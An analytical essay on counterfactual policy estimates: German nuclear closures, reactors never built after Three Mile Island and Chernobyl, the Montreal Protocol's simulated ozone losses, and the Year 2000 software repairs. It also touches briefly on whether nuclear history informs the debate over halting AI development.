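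Under the 2010 plan, Germany's newest reactors would still be running, and the country would need less imported gas and coal for its power stations, but about as much petrol and heating oil as it does now. The crisis therefore adds to the cost of the closures when they are judged by their outcome. Existing estimates leave this cost out because they use fuel prices from the 2010s, when there was no comparable crisis. The crisis adds no cost compared with the 2000 plan, under which all the reactors would have closed by about 2022.

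The crisis is weak evidence about whether the decision was reasonable when the government made it. The risk to fuel supplies was already known in 2011, since Russia had cut the flow of gas through Ukraine in 2006 and again in 2009. A shortage fifteen years later confirms that the danger was real but is little help in judging how probable it was, just as a meltdown at a French reactor in 2026 would not prove that Merkel had been right. A better criticism is that her government does not seem to have weighed the danger at all. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, it carried out no cost-benefit assessment of the decision. An assessment could have included the risk of a fuel crisis, as well as the deaths from coal smoke, which researchers already knew how to estimate.

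The closure of the last three reactors was in effect a later decision, made by a government that knew more. Deschenes wrote in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, that Germany was getting 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia. Published estimates of the harm to health were also available by then. The government postponed the closure by only a few months. It could answer that operators had spent a decade preparing to stop, and that new fuel and safety reviews would have taken time. The 2011 decision had created these practical obstacles, which made it harder to act on new information.

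If the exit is irreversible, as Merz claims, then Germany lost option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, and none of the yearly estimates include that loss. At first, in March 2011, the government only suspended eight reactors. It could have kept them in working order for a few years, paying for staff and maintenance, while engineers studied what had gone wrong in Japan. Instead, Germany closed the plants for good and operators began to dismantle them. Japan's halt had no fixed end, and operators kept many of their reactors and have been restarting some since 2015. People in both countries can now argue that the response to Fukushima went too far, but only Japan's government can still do much to reverse it.

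## Nuclear plants that were never built

Economists who studied Germany's nuclear closures knew where each reactor stood and how much electricity it had produced, so they could put the closed reactors back into a model of the power grid. Nobody has such records for reactors that utilities never built. To estimate how many lives those reactors would have saved, an analyst has to guess how many there would have been, what they would have cost, how often they would have failed and which coal plants they would have replaced. These guesses depend on each other. Cheaper reactors would have attracted more orders, and builders with more orders usually learn to build more cheaply, so a small error in the estimates for the 1980s becomes a large one by the 2010s.

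### Counting the missing reactors

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster left the world with 389 fewer reactors. Their preliminary draft covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. For each country and year, they recorded how many operating reactors the country gained or lost, and then compared the years before and after the accident:

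yearly growth in reactors = the country's usual growth + β × (1 after Chernobyl, 0 before) + error

After the accident, the average country added an estimated 0.3 fewer reactors a year (β = −0.301). Multiplying 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 fewer reactors. Almost all of the fall happened in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985.

The paper estimates the years of life lost because reactors were not built, using satellite measurements of airborne particles from 2001 to 2020. Particle levels over the city nearest each nuclear plant fell by about a fifth after the plant started up. The paper converts this drop into a gain in life expectancy with the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index and multiplies it by the number of people affected. By this estimate, each plant saved 816,058 life-years on average, so 389 would have saved about 318 million. By extending earlier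 national trends, the paper attributes 141 million of the lost life-years to the United States and 33 million to Britain.

Two steps in this calculation probably make the total too high. First, it multiplies 389 reactors by 816,058 life-years, which is the gain from a whole plant, and a plant often has several reactors. The United States has 93 reactors at 54 plants. At that ratio, 389 reactors would make about 226 plants, and the total would fall to about 184 million life-years. Second, the calculation gives a plant missing since 2020 the same weight as one missing since 1990. The index measures the gain from breathing cleaner air for a lifetime, so much of the loss attributed to the years since 1986 would come later.

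Other choices by Makarin and colleagues were cautious. When they adjusted for national income or for each country's long-run trend, the fall in growth was at least twice as large, which would imply roughly 790 to 880 missing reactors. They also used the smallest of their five estimates of the effect on pollution. Even that seems high, because cars, farms and factories produce particles too, and a new nuclear plant may replace a coal plant far from the nearest city. They warn against taking the total literally. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), thinks the index they used is somewhat high but accepts that the loss of reactors led to far more deaths than the accident did.

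The paper's estimate does not subtract the deaths from accidents that more reactors might have caused, because meltdowns are too rare to measure. If utilities had added the 389 reactors evenly over 38 years, the reactors would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. Engineers calculate that older American designs suffer core damage once in 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about 0.4 accidents. The historical record of three meltdown accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years implies about one. Most estimates put Chernobyl's eventual death toll in the thousands or tens of thousands, so one more accident would offset only a small part of even the reduced estimate. Stopping construction also made accidents more likely in one way, because democracies kept old reactors running for longer. The paper estimates that this raised the predicted risk of an incident in democracies by about a quarter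 of the average level, relative to other countries.

### When the slowdown began

The study has no comparison group of countries unaffected by Chernobyl, so it attributes any worldwide change after 1986 to the accident. The timing suggests that much of the change had started earlier. A reactor takes about seven and a half years on average from the start of construction to commercial operation (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*), so most reactors that might have opened in 1988 would have had to start construction around 1980. American regulators issued about 11 construction permits a year from the mid-1960s through the 1970s, with a peak of 23 in 1974, and then none between 1979 and 2012. Few new American reactors could have opened in the 1990s even without the Chernobyl accident.

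Chernobyl could still have delayed or stopped reactors already under construction. In an earlier account of the same research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, Qian (2023) attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. The link is clear in Italy, where voters backed a referendum in 1987 that led the country to close its existing plants and prohibit new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

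Poberejsky and Gex blame a different accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They compared the United States with a weighted mixture of other countries and concluded that without the accident it would have 200 more reactors. They also assumed that continued research would have made reactors about three times as powerful. In their counterfactual, nuclear power replaces all American coal power by 2002 and prevents 2.3 million premature deaths by 2020. Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing American reactors to Chernobyl. Most of these must be among the 200 that Poberejsky and Gex attribute to Three Mile Island, so adding the two death tolls would count many of the same deaths twice.

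About 40% of American reactor cancellations happened before the Three Mile Island accident, according to research that Poberejsky and Gex cite. They also note that electricity demand was growing too slowly to use all the planned reactors. Counting only new reactors understates how much nuclear output grew after construction stopped. American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and about 90% by 2000, which is equivalent to enlarging the fleet by half.

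### If costs had kept falling

A larger estimate comes from Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, who asked what would have happened if the industry's early progress had continued. A learning rate is the share by which cost falls each time the total capacity built doubles. At a learning rate of L, the cost after n doublings is

starting cost × (1 − L)^n

Lang used construction costs from seven countries that together built 58% of the world's power reactors. In the United States, costs fell by 23% with each doubling of world capacity until the late 1960s, when builders worldwide had begun 32 gigawatts of reactors. After that, American costs rose by 94% with each doubling. Costs also began to rise in the other countries with early programmes, though usually less steeply.

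By 2015 world capacity had doubled almost four more times, to 497 gigawatts. If costs had continued to fall by 23% with each doubling, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015, instead of around $4,000. The early trend implies a cost of about $980 per kilowatt at the turning point. If costs had stayed at that level, reactors would now cost about a quarter of what they do. The claim that they could have cost a tenth depends on costs continuing to fall for another 45 years.

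Lang then imagined two rates of construction. If utilities had kept opening 30 gigawatts a year, roughly the rate of the mid-1980s, nuclear plants would have produced 69,000 extra terawatt-hours by 2015. Lang assumed that coal power causes 60 deaths per terawatt-hour, so the extra nuclear power would have prevented about 4.1 million deaths. If construction had kept accelerating as it did before 1976, reactors would have supplied 66% of the world's electricity in 2015 and prevented 9.5 million deaths in total.

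The death rate of 60 comes from figures compiled by a blogger, and Lang thinks it may be too low for the older coal plants of the 1980s. Jarvis and colleagues' higher estimate for Germany works out at about 30. The larger total also assumes that far cheaper electricity would not have led people to use more of it. In the journal version, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates; Disruption and Global Benefits Forgone*, Lang concedes that reactors would probably not have replaced all coal power, because demand would have risen.

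The early learning rate is open to doubt. Lang took his data from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the data included misleading figures for experimental and demonstration reactors. Such reactors tend to be small and expensive per kilowatt, so the move to larger ones produces a steep fall in cost that cannot continue indefinitely. American manufacturers also sold some reactors at fixed prices in the 1960s and lost money on them, which made the technology look cheaper than it was, just before costs appeared to soar.

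The data also leave out interest. If a builder spends money evenly and borrows at 8%, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a reactor that takes five years to build, and about 64% if it takes twelve. Costs without interest therefore understate how badly slow projects turned out.

### Regulation, demand and construction

Lang did not investigate why costs turned upward. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) nonetheless claims that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. The only history of reactor costs it cites is Lang's, where the tenfold gap is between actual costs and projected costs that no utility ever paid.

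Coal plants provide a better test, since they need many of the same workers and materials. According to the journal version of Lang's paper, the cost of American coal plants less than doubled between 1968 and 2006, while the cost of reactors rose about sevenfold for those begun between 1968 and 1978. General increases in wages and prices explain only part of the rise in reactor costs, and politics seems to explain some of the rest. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that states with stronger environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. If those states were just expensive places to build, their coal plants should have cost more too.

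The direct cost of following the rules is fairly small. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate of about $60 million a year for the average American plant, or roughly $4 per megawatt-hour. Delay and redesign can cost much more. Regulators often introduced new requirements during construction, so builders had to change finished work. Makarin and colleagues also found that fossil fuel companies gave more to American politicians after Chernobyl, and that politicians who received this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches. This is good evidence that competitors exploited the accident, but it doesn't show how many reactors they stopped.

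Other countries' experience suggests that nuclear costs need not rise as they did in the United States. Lovering and colleagues found much milder increases in many countries and concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. Lang analysed their data and found that, with each doubling of a country's own nuclear capacity, costs doubled in the United States, rose by 10% in France and fell by 12% in South Korea. France is still a difficult case for people who blame regulation. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler 2010) found that construction costs there rose substantially despite standard designs, central control and stable rules.

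Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" expenses such as supervising workers, rather than to reactor hardware (*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, 2020). They also found that the cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the rise. However, a change in the rules can leave hundreds of workers waiting for new drawings, so regulation may have caused some of the soft expenses.

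Bad management also did harm. A public power company in Washington State tried to build five plants at three sites with three different reactor designs, and the project ended in what was then one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history. Investors remain wary, and Weibezahn, Steigerwald and Aghahosseini (2026) note that financing schemes for new reactors increasingly shift the construction risk to taxpayers or electricity customers.

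None of these studies assigns each cause a percentage of the whole slowdown. Poberejsky and Gex attribute most of the American decline to the response to Three Mile Island, though they grant that weak demand and cost overruns came first. Makarin and colleagues emphasise politics after Chernobyl. Eash-Gates and colleagues give the largest role to construction, but they explain costs, not the number of orders. Weak demand best explains the cancellations of the 1970s, and looser regulation would have done less to remove it than to remove the other causes. Lighter and more predictable rules would probably have led utilities to build more American reactors than they did, but far fewer than the early trends implied.

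### How the cost trend changes the death toll

Suppose a country bans new reactors. It needs one new power station every year, and each produces 8 terawatt-hours a year. Without the ban, its utilities would build whichever was cheaper at each site, a reactor or a coal plant. Electricity from a new coal plant costs between $40 and $80 per megawatt-hour, depending on the distance to the mines, and the sites are spread evenly over that range. A new reactor costs $60 per megawatt-hour when the ban begins, so utilities would have chosen reactors at half the sites. Coal smoke kills 25 people per terawatt-hour, or 200 a year for each coal plant.

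The number of deaths the ban causes depends on what would have happened to the price of new reactors:

| Price of new reactors without the ban | Deaths after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to $40 over 30 years | 5,600 | 24,400 | 60,000 |
| Stays at $60 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| Rises steadily to $80 over 30 years | 4,400 | 15,600 | 30,000 |
| Rises to $80 over 10 years and stays there | 3,300 | 8,300 | 13,300 |

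The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest after ten years, but four and a half times the lowest after thirty. Lang assumed that gas causes 4 deaths per terawatt-hour and coal causes 60. At that ratio, all of the figures would be more than 90% lower if utilities had built gas plants in place of reactors.

In the last row, utilities stop choosing reactors after ten years even though reactors would still save lives. At $7.9 million per death, the value Jarvis and colleagues used for Germany, coal smoke does almost $200 of harm per megawatt-hour. A reactor that produced electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour would be well worth building, but no utility would choose it over coal at $80 unless the government made coal plants pay for the deaths they cause. France drew 75% of its electricity from reactors by 1989 despite rising costs, because its government had decided to build them. So some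 of the deaths that people attribute to nuclear regulation happened because governments let power companies pollute for free, and repealing the nuclear rules would not have prevented them.

### Slow losses and visible catastrophes

Jeffrey Heninger accepts that nuclear regulation did some harm but argues that society coped without much trouble. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, he recalls that the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted in 1973 that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. The economy kept growing, though probably more slowly than it would have with more nuclear power, and other industries kept innovating. The country avoided the nuclear war, economic collapse or police state that someone might have expected in 1978 if they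 had known how few reactors it would build over the next 45 years.

Heninger uses this history to argue against writers who predict that a long halt to AI would end in stagnation, tyranny or death. The history is good evidence that a rich democracy can largely stop building a technology for decades with ordinary laws and regulators, but much weaker evidence that the halt did little harm, because people rarely notice a loss that is slow and spread out. Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, notes that much of the benefit of more nuclear plants would have been better public health, which no company could have profited from.

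The estimates show how large a loss could go unnoticed. Lang's accelerating scenario implies 540,000 avoidable deaths in 2015, which is more than most wars kill in a year but only about 1% of all deaths worldwide. Makarin and colleagues calculate a loss of 141 million life-years for the United States, or about five days per person for each year since 1986. Both figures are probably too high, but even if they were correct, most people would have noticed nothing unusual in those years. The calm that Heninger describes would look much the same whether the true toll was a few thousand or several million.

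His argument can hold even if a halt does great harm, because he weighs that harm against the risk of human extinction. Scott Alexander, one of the writers he answers, puts that risk at about 20% for AI. But the nuclear case may be a poor guide to how much harm a halt would do. Coal and gas plants supplied the electricity that the missing reactors would have produced, so Americans lost clean air and perhaps some growth, but they still had power. A halt could do more harm when the technology has no substitute, and some people believe that nothing else can deliver the medical advances they expect from AI.

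## The ozone layer and the Year 2000 bug: disasters said to have been averted

The case against nuclear restrictions rests on lost benefits, while other cases rest on disasters said to have been averted. The best known concerns the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. It is unusually strong because scientists knew how the banned gases damaged the ozone layer and had seen the damage begin before most of the ban took effect. They still had to guess how much of these gases industry would have kept making without the treaty. Supporters of the Year 2000 computer repairs make a similar claim with much weaker evidence.

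### How CFCs destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in aerosol cans and foams, because they don't burn, are not very toxic and react with almost nothing. Their low reactivity also lets them survive in the air for decades.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would eventually drift up into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains most of its ozone. There, strong ultraviolet light would break off their chlorine atoms, which would attack ozone in two steps:

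Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, then gives that atom up in a second reaction and can react with ozone again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA, so less ozone means more skin cancer.

Scientists knew the mechanism, but their early forecasts were unreliable. Between 1979 and 1984 the US National Research Council cut its estimate of the eventual global ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%, as laboratories revised their measurements of the reactions. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, which no model had predicted.

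The models had left out the effect of clouds. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica each winter, and clouds form in that air. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, fairly harmless chlorine compounds turn into reactive ones, which begin destroying ozone when sunlight returns in spring. In August and September 1987, instruments on a NASA aircraft that flew into the hole showed ozone dropping sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations, rose.

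Governments signed the treaty on 16 September 1987, before scientists had published those measurements. It only required rich countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996.

### A simulated world without the treaty

To estimate what the treaty prevented, atmospheric scientists simulate what they call the "world avoided". In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) assumed that nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting substances and that production grew by 3% a year. They converted production into concentrations in the air and fed these into a model that calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together, because each affects the others. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so when it disappears, the air cools and the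 winds change, which affects the remaining ozone. They then compared the simulated atmosphere with the real one of 1980 and with a simulation in which the treaty exists.

In the unregulated simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The losses over the poles last all year instead of only in spring. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

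The tropical collapse is the most alarming result but among the least certain. It depends on the air cooling past a threshold, so a modest error in the simulated temperature could shift its date by years. *It's official*, a review on a geology blog, points out that the simulation leaves out how the extra CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would affect sea surface temperatures, and how the extra ultraviolet light would affect the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. These omissions make the date of the collapse doubtful, but not the finding that ozone would have declined severely.

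Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) extended the simulation to plants in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*. Their calculation also assumed that CFC use would have kept rising by 3% a year, according to UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which damages plants, so they absorb less carbon dioxide and more of it stays in the air. Young told Eos, an earth science magazine, that by the end of the simulation, around 2100, plants take up only 15% as much carbon as they do in a world with the treaty. The extra carbon dioxide comes to 115–235 parts per million, enough to warm the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C.

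The larger figure of 2.5°C, in Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance*, also includes the heat that the CFCs would have trapped. This heat makes up most of the total and is the more certain part, because laboratories can measure how much heat a CFC molecule absorbs. No experiment has exposed a forest for decades to the ultraviolet light simulated for the 2090s, so researchers have to extrapolate the damage to plants from experiments in much milder conditions.

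### Counting the skin cancers

The most widely quoted health figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its model uses satellite measurements of ozone to calculate how much ultraviolet light would reach the ground under two projections of future emissions. It then uses the known relationship between exposure and disease to estimate the number of cases in each US county and generation. The number of cases prevented is the difference between the totals for the two projections.

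Compared with no controls, EPA (2020) expects the treaty and its later amendments to prevent 63 million cataracts and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths, in addition to the 443 million cases of skin cancer mentioned earlier. These totals cover everyone born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. Only about one in 200 of the prevented cancers would have been fatal, because most skin cancers are treatable.

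ACOM, the American atmospheric chemistry laboratory that helped build the model, credits the original 1987 treaty with only about half of the prevented cancers and 1.0 million of the prevented deaths. The original treaty alone would have slowed the buildup of chlorine without stopping it, so the benefit of the 1987 decision depends partly on whether it also gets credit for the stricter decisions that followed.

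The totals are sensitive to assumptions because much of the benefit comes late. In the simulation without controls, ultraviolet light increases most in the second half of this century, so many of the cancers would occur in people who have not been born yet, and the number of cancers depends heavily on how long CFC production would have kept growing. People would probably also have covered up or stayed indoors as the sun became more dangerous, which would have prevented some cancers, though having to avoid daylight is also a harm.

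### The ozone layer since the ban

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of the treaty's effect. WMO (2026), the World Meteorological Organization's yearly bulletin, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, on 29 September, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals had hardly changed, but the polar vortex was unusually strong, which kept the air cold for longer.

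The 2026 ozone hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, told The Pulse of NH (*Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026) that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. This estimate of the treaty's effect is also a counterfactual, but a modest one, because it uses a measured concentration and weather that occurred.

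The upper stratosphere is a better place to look for a trend, because weather matters less there and the reactions that Molina and Rowland described cause most of the ozone loss. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) shows that ozone at an altitude of about 42 kilometres fell from the 1970s to the mid-1990s and has slowly recovered since about 2000. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

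The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme have now issued the executive summary of the next assessment, and the main report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Recovery may take up to a decade longer than projected in 2022 because of space debris and emissions of feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use to make other products, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

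### What governments would have done without the treaty

All of this is good evidence that CFCs destroy ozone and that cutting them helps. It doesn't show that production would have grown by 3% a year until 2065 without the treaty. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that in 1987 the air held 18 times the quantity of CFCs that escaped into it that year, and that 1.25% of the CFCs in the air break down each year, which are both roughly realistic. Then

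CFCs next year = CFCs this year × 0.9875 + new emissions

| Emissions after 1987 | Highest level by 2065 (1987 = 1) | Level in 2065 |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 3% a year | 13 | 13 |
| Grow 1% a year | 5 | 5 |
| Stay constant | 3 | 3 |
| Grow 3% a year until 2010, then fall 10% a year | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Grow 3% a year until 2000, then fall 10% a year | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The first row shows the world the simulations modelled. It would have come about only if governments had done nothing for 78 years while the hole spread and sunburn became a daily danger. If they had acted thirteen years late, CFCs would have peaked at about twice their 1987 level. That would still have done serious harm, since the 1987 level was already high enough to open a hole over Antarctica every spring, but it would not have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone.

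There are good reasons to think that governments would have acted. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans around the same time. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) cites an official American estimate from the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it almost $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined in. *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) found that many countries cut their emissions in the late 1980s by more than the treaty required, and suggested that the treaty may largely have formalized cuts they were willing to make anyway. But companies could see the treaty coming and may have cut early for that reason, which weakens the argument.

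Other evidence suggests that the treaty mattered a great deal. World production of the main CFCs fell after the first aerosol bans but rose again in the 1980s as manufacturers found more uses for them. Demand for refrigerators was about to soar in China and India. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and in 1990 created a fund to help poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Without the treaty, production might have moved to other countries. Even with a ban in force, atmospheric scientists detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC after 2012 and traced much of it to eastern China, where factories had been using the chemical to make foam.

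People at the time could not predict the politics either. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did and had been "pretty naive about the politics". Young said he hoped the world would never have reached the catastrophe in his simulation, but he added that threats to the ozone layer still exist, such as unregulated use of CFCs. Advanced Science News took his remarks from a Lancaster University press release for its article *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*.

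The simulations are therefore better read as a forecast of what unlimited CFC use would do than as an estimate of what the treaty achieved. Estimates for earlier years need much less guesswork about politics. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* found that, without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 and a deep hole would have opened over the Arctic in 2011. Much of that damage would have happened even if governments had acted in 2000, because CFCs released in the 1990s would still have been in the air.

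### The price of asthma inhalers

The ban also did some harm, and economists have measured part of it. Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug into the lungs, and the treaty exempted them for years as an essential use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then banned CFC inhalers containing albuterol, the most common drug for relieving an asthma attack, from the end of 2008. This took cheap generic inhalers off the market. The replacements used a different propellant, and patents protected them from generic competition.

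Jena, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban*, followed the insurance claims of about 109,000 adults and 37,000 children with asthma from 2004 to 2010. Patients' average payment per albuterol prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 just after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. Using differences in what patients paid, the study estimated that each extra $10 reduced the share of adults using an albuterol inhaler by 0.92 percentage points and the share of children by 0.54. At those rates, the initial increase of $11.40 would have led about one adult in a hundred, and a smaller share of children, to go without an inhaler. The study found no significant increase in hospital stays, emergency visits or doctor visits for asthma.

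This harm is much easier to estimate than the benefits of the ban, because the change was sudden and insurers recorded every purchase. But the study covers only people with private insurance. Patients without it had to pay the full price of a branded inhaler, often two or three times what a generic had cost, and they were the most likely to stop using the drug. So the study probably understates the harm, and its reassuring result on hospital visits may not apply to the poorest patients.

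The choice of baseline matters here too. Inhalers never accounted for more than about 1% of peak world CFC production, so the treaty could have permitted them for another decade and still prevented nearly all of the damage to the ozone layer. Compared with that alternative, the inhaler ban did a small but real harm for very little benefit. The FDA could reply that a permanent exemption would have encouraged other industries to ask for their own, and that CFCs were becoming harder to obtain anyway. Patents also caused much of the harm, since patients would have paid less from the start if generic companies had been free to copy the new inhalers.

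### The Year 2000 repairs

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 99 in 1999 and correctly get 39. In 2000 it would subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60. The result might be a refused payment, a pension sent to the wrong person or a crash. Programmers could fix this by rewriting every date with four digits or by using a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program reads low numbers, such as 00 to 19, as 2000 to 2019.

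The consultancy Gartner forecast that the work would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, or 1% to 2% of the world's yearly output. The US Department of Commerce put American spending at about $100 billion. Both figures are rough, because companies had no common way of deciding what to include. They also overstate the cost of the repairs, since many companies replaced old systems that they would have replaced soon anyway.

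The faults that appeared around 1 January 2000 were mostly minor. The Pentagon lost the use, for some hours, of a ground station that processed spy satellite images. Monitoring equipment failed at some Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone. In Britain, thousands of card terminals had begun rejecting payments a few days earlier because they checked dates several days ahead. Shopkeepers went back to paper slips.

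One of the worst failures occurred at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, which used a program that estimated each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, partly from her age. From January 2000 the program got the ages wrong, and more than 150 women received incorrect results before staff noticed in May. Four of them were carrying affected babies and had been told that their risk was low.

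The quiet January is another case of the preparedness paradox, since both defenders and critics of the repairs can claim it as evidence.

### Countries and firms that did little

The critics' best evidence comes from countries and firms that prepared little. Italy organised its national effort late, and Russia spent little for a country of its size. The US State Department was worried enough to let embassy staff and their families leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova before the new year. None of these countries had serious trouble. Many small American firms had said in surveys that they would wait and fix whatever broke, and they did not have widespread failures in January. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K Scare*, concluded that most of the worldwide spending was unproductive or at least misdirected.

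This is strong evidence against the prediction that unprepared countries would come to a standstill. It is weaker evidence that the repairs as a whole were unnecessary, because Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers corrected their products for customers everywhere. An Italian bank that updated its software benefited from American engineers' work. Late starters could also learn from early ones which equipment was safe to ignore. *The Journey to Y2K* (2000), the final report of the US president's council on the problem, added that countries outside the richest group depended less on computers.

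Repairs that benefit several countries distort comparisons between them, as electricity imports did for Germany. Suppose a country would have had 100 serious failures if nobody anywhere had repaired anything. Its foreign suppliers fix most of the software it uses, so it has only 20 failures despite spending nothing on repairs. A similar neighbour also pays for its own repairs and has 5. An observer who compares the two will conclude that repairs prevent 15 failures, although the suppliers' repairs and the neighbour's own together prevented 95 there.

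Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Repairs worldwide prevented 95 failures in the second country, but that country's own spending prevented only 15 of them. So the repairs could have been well worth their total cost even if much of the spending by individual governments and firms was wasted. Quiggin's criticism fits the later, more cautious spending better than the big suppliers' work.

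Small firms are a poor guide to large ones for a related reason. A shop with a dozen employees bought its accounting program from a supplier, which fixed it. Banks, insurers and government agencies ran millions of lines of old code that their own staff had written and nobody else could correct. The most informative comparison would be with large organisations that left such code alone, but hardly any did, because their managers knew it would fail.

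Some programmers who used windowing had set the limit at 2020, expecting someone to replace their programs before then. In January 2020 a few of those programs apparently failed, and parking meters in New York stopped taking cards. Engineers fixed the problem within days. This small test supports Quiggin's view that waiting for a breakdown would often have been good enough. But the failures in 2020 were few and scattered, so engineers could give each one their full attention. In 2000 a bank might have faced hundreds at once, while its suppliers and customers faced their own. The Sheffield error also shows the limits of waiting, because people may not notice when a program gives a wrong but believable answer.

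### Why the ozone claim is easier to check

Scientists and programmers both understood the mechanism that worried them. Anyone could set a computer's clock forward and watch a program miscalculate an age. But scientists could estimate the total damage more reliably than programmers could. Chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way everywhere, so a chemist can measure the reaction in a laboratory and use it to calculate the loss over a continent, as long as the model includes the clouds. A faulty date has different consequences in a payroll program than in a parking meter, and no general law connects them.

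The British Antarctic Survey had also been measuring ozone since the 1950s, so it could show that damage had begun and how fast it was growing before worldwide restrictions on CFCs began. Modellers could test their calculations against that record, whereas people who model the risks of advanced AI mostly have nothing comparable. Some Year 2000 failures did happen early. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his cash registers because they crashed when customers used cards that expired in 2000. But nobody added such cases up, and a list of lawsuits and anecdotes can't show how many failures there would have been without the repairs.

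No country could serve as a comparison for the ozone layer, so scientists compared different parts of the atmosphere. The chemistry predicts heavy losses near 40 kilometres and over Antarctica in spring, and much smaller losses in the lower stratosphere over the tropics. Measurements roughly match that pattern. The chemistry also predicts that losses will stop growing once chlorine stops rising, as they did around 2000. A change in the sun's output or a run of large volcanic eruptions would not produce the same combination.

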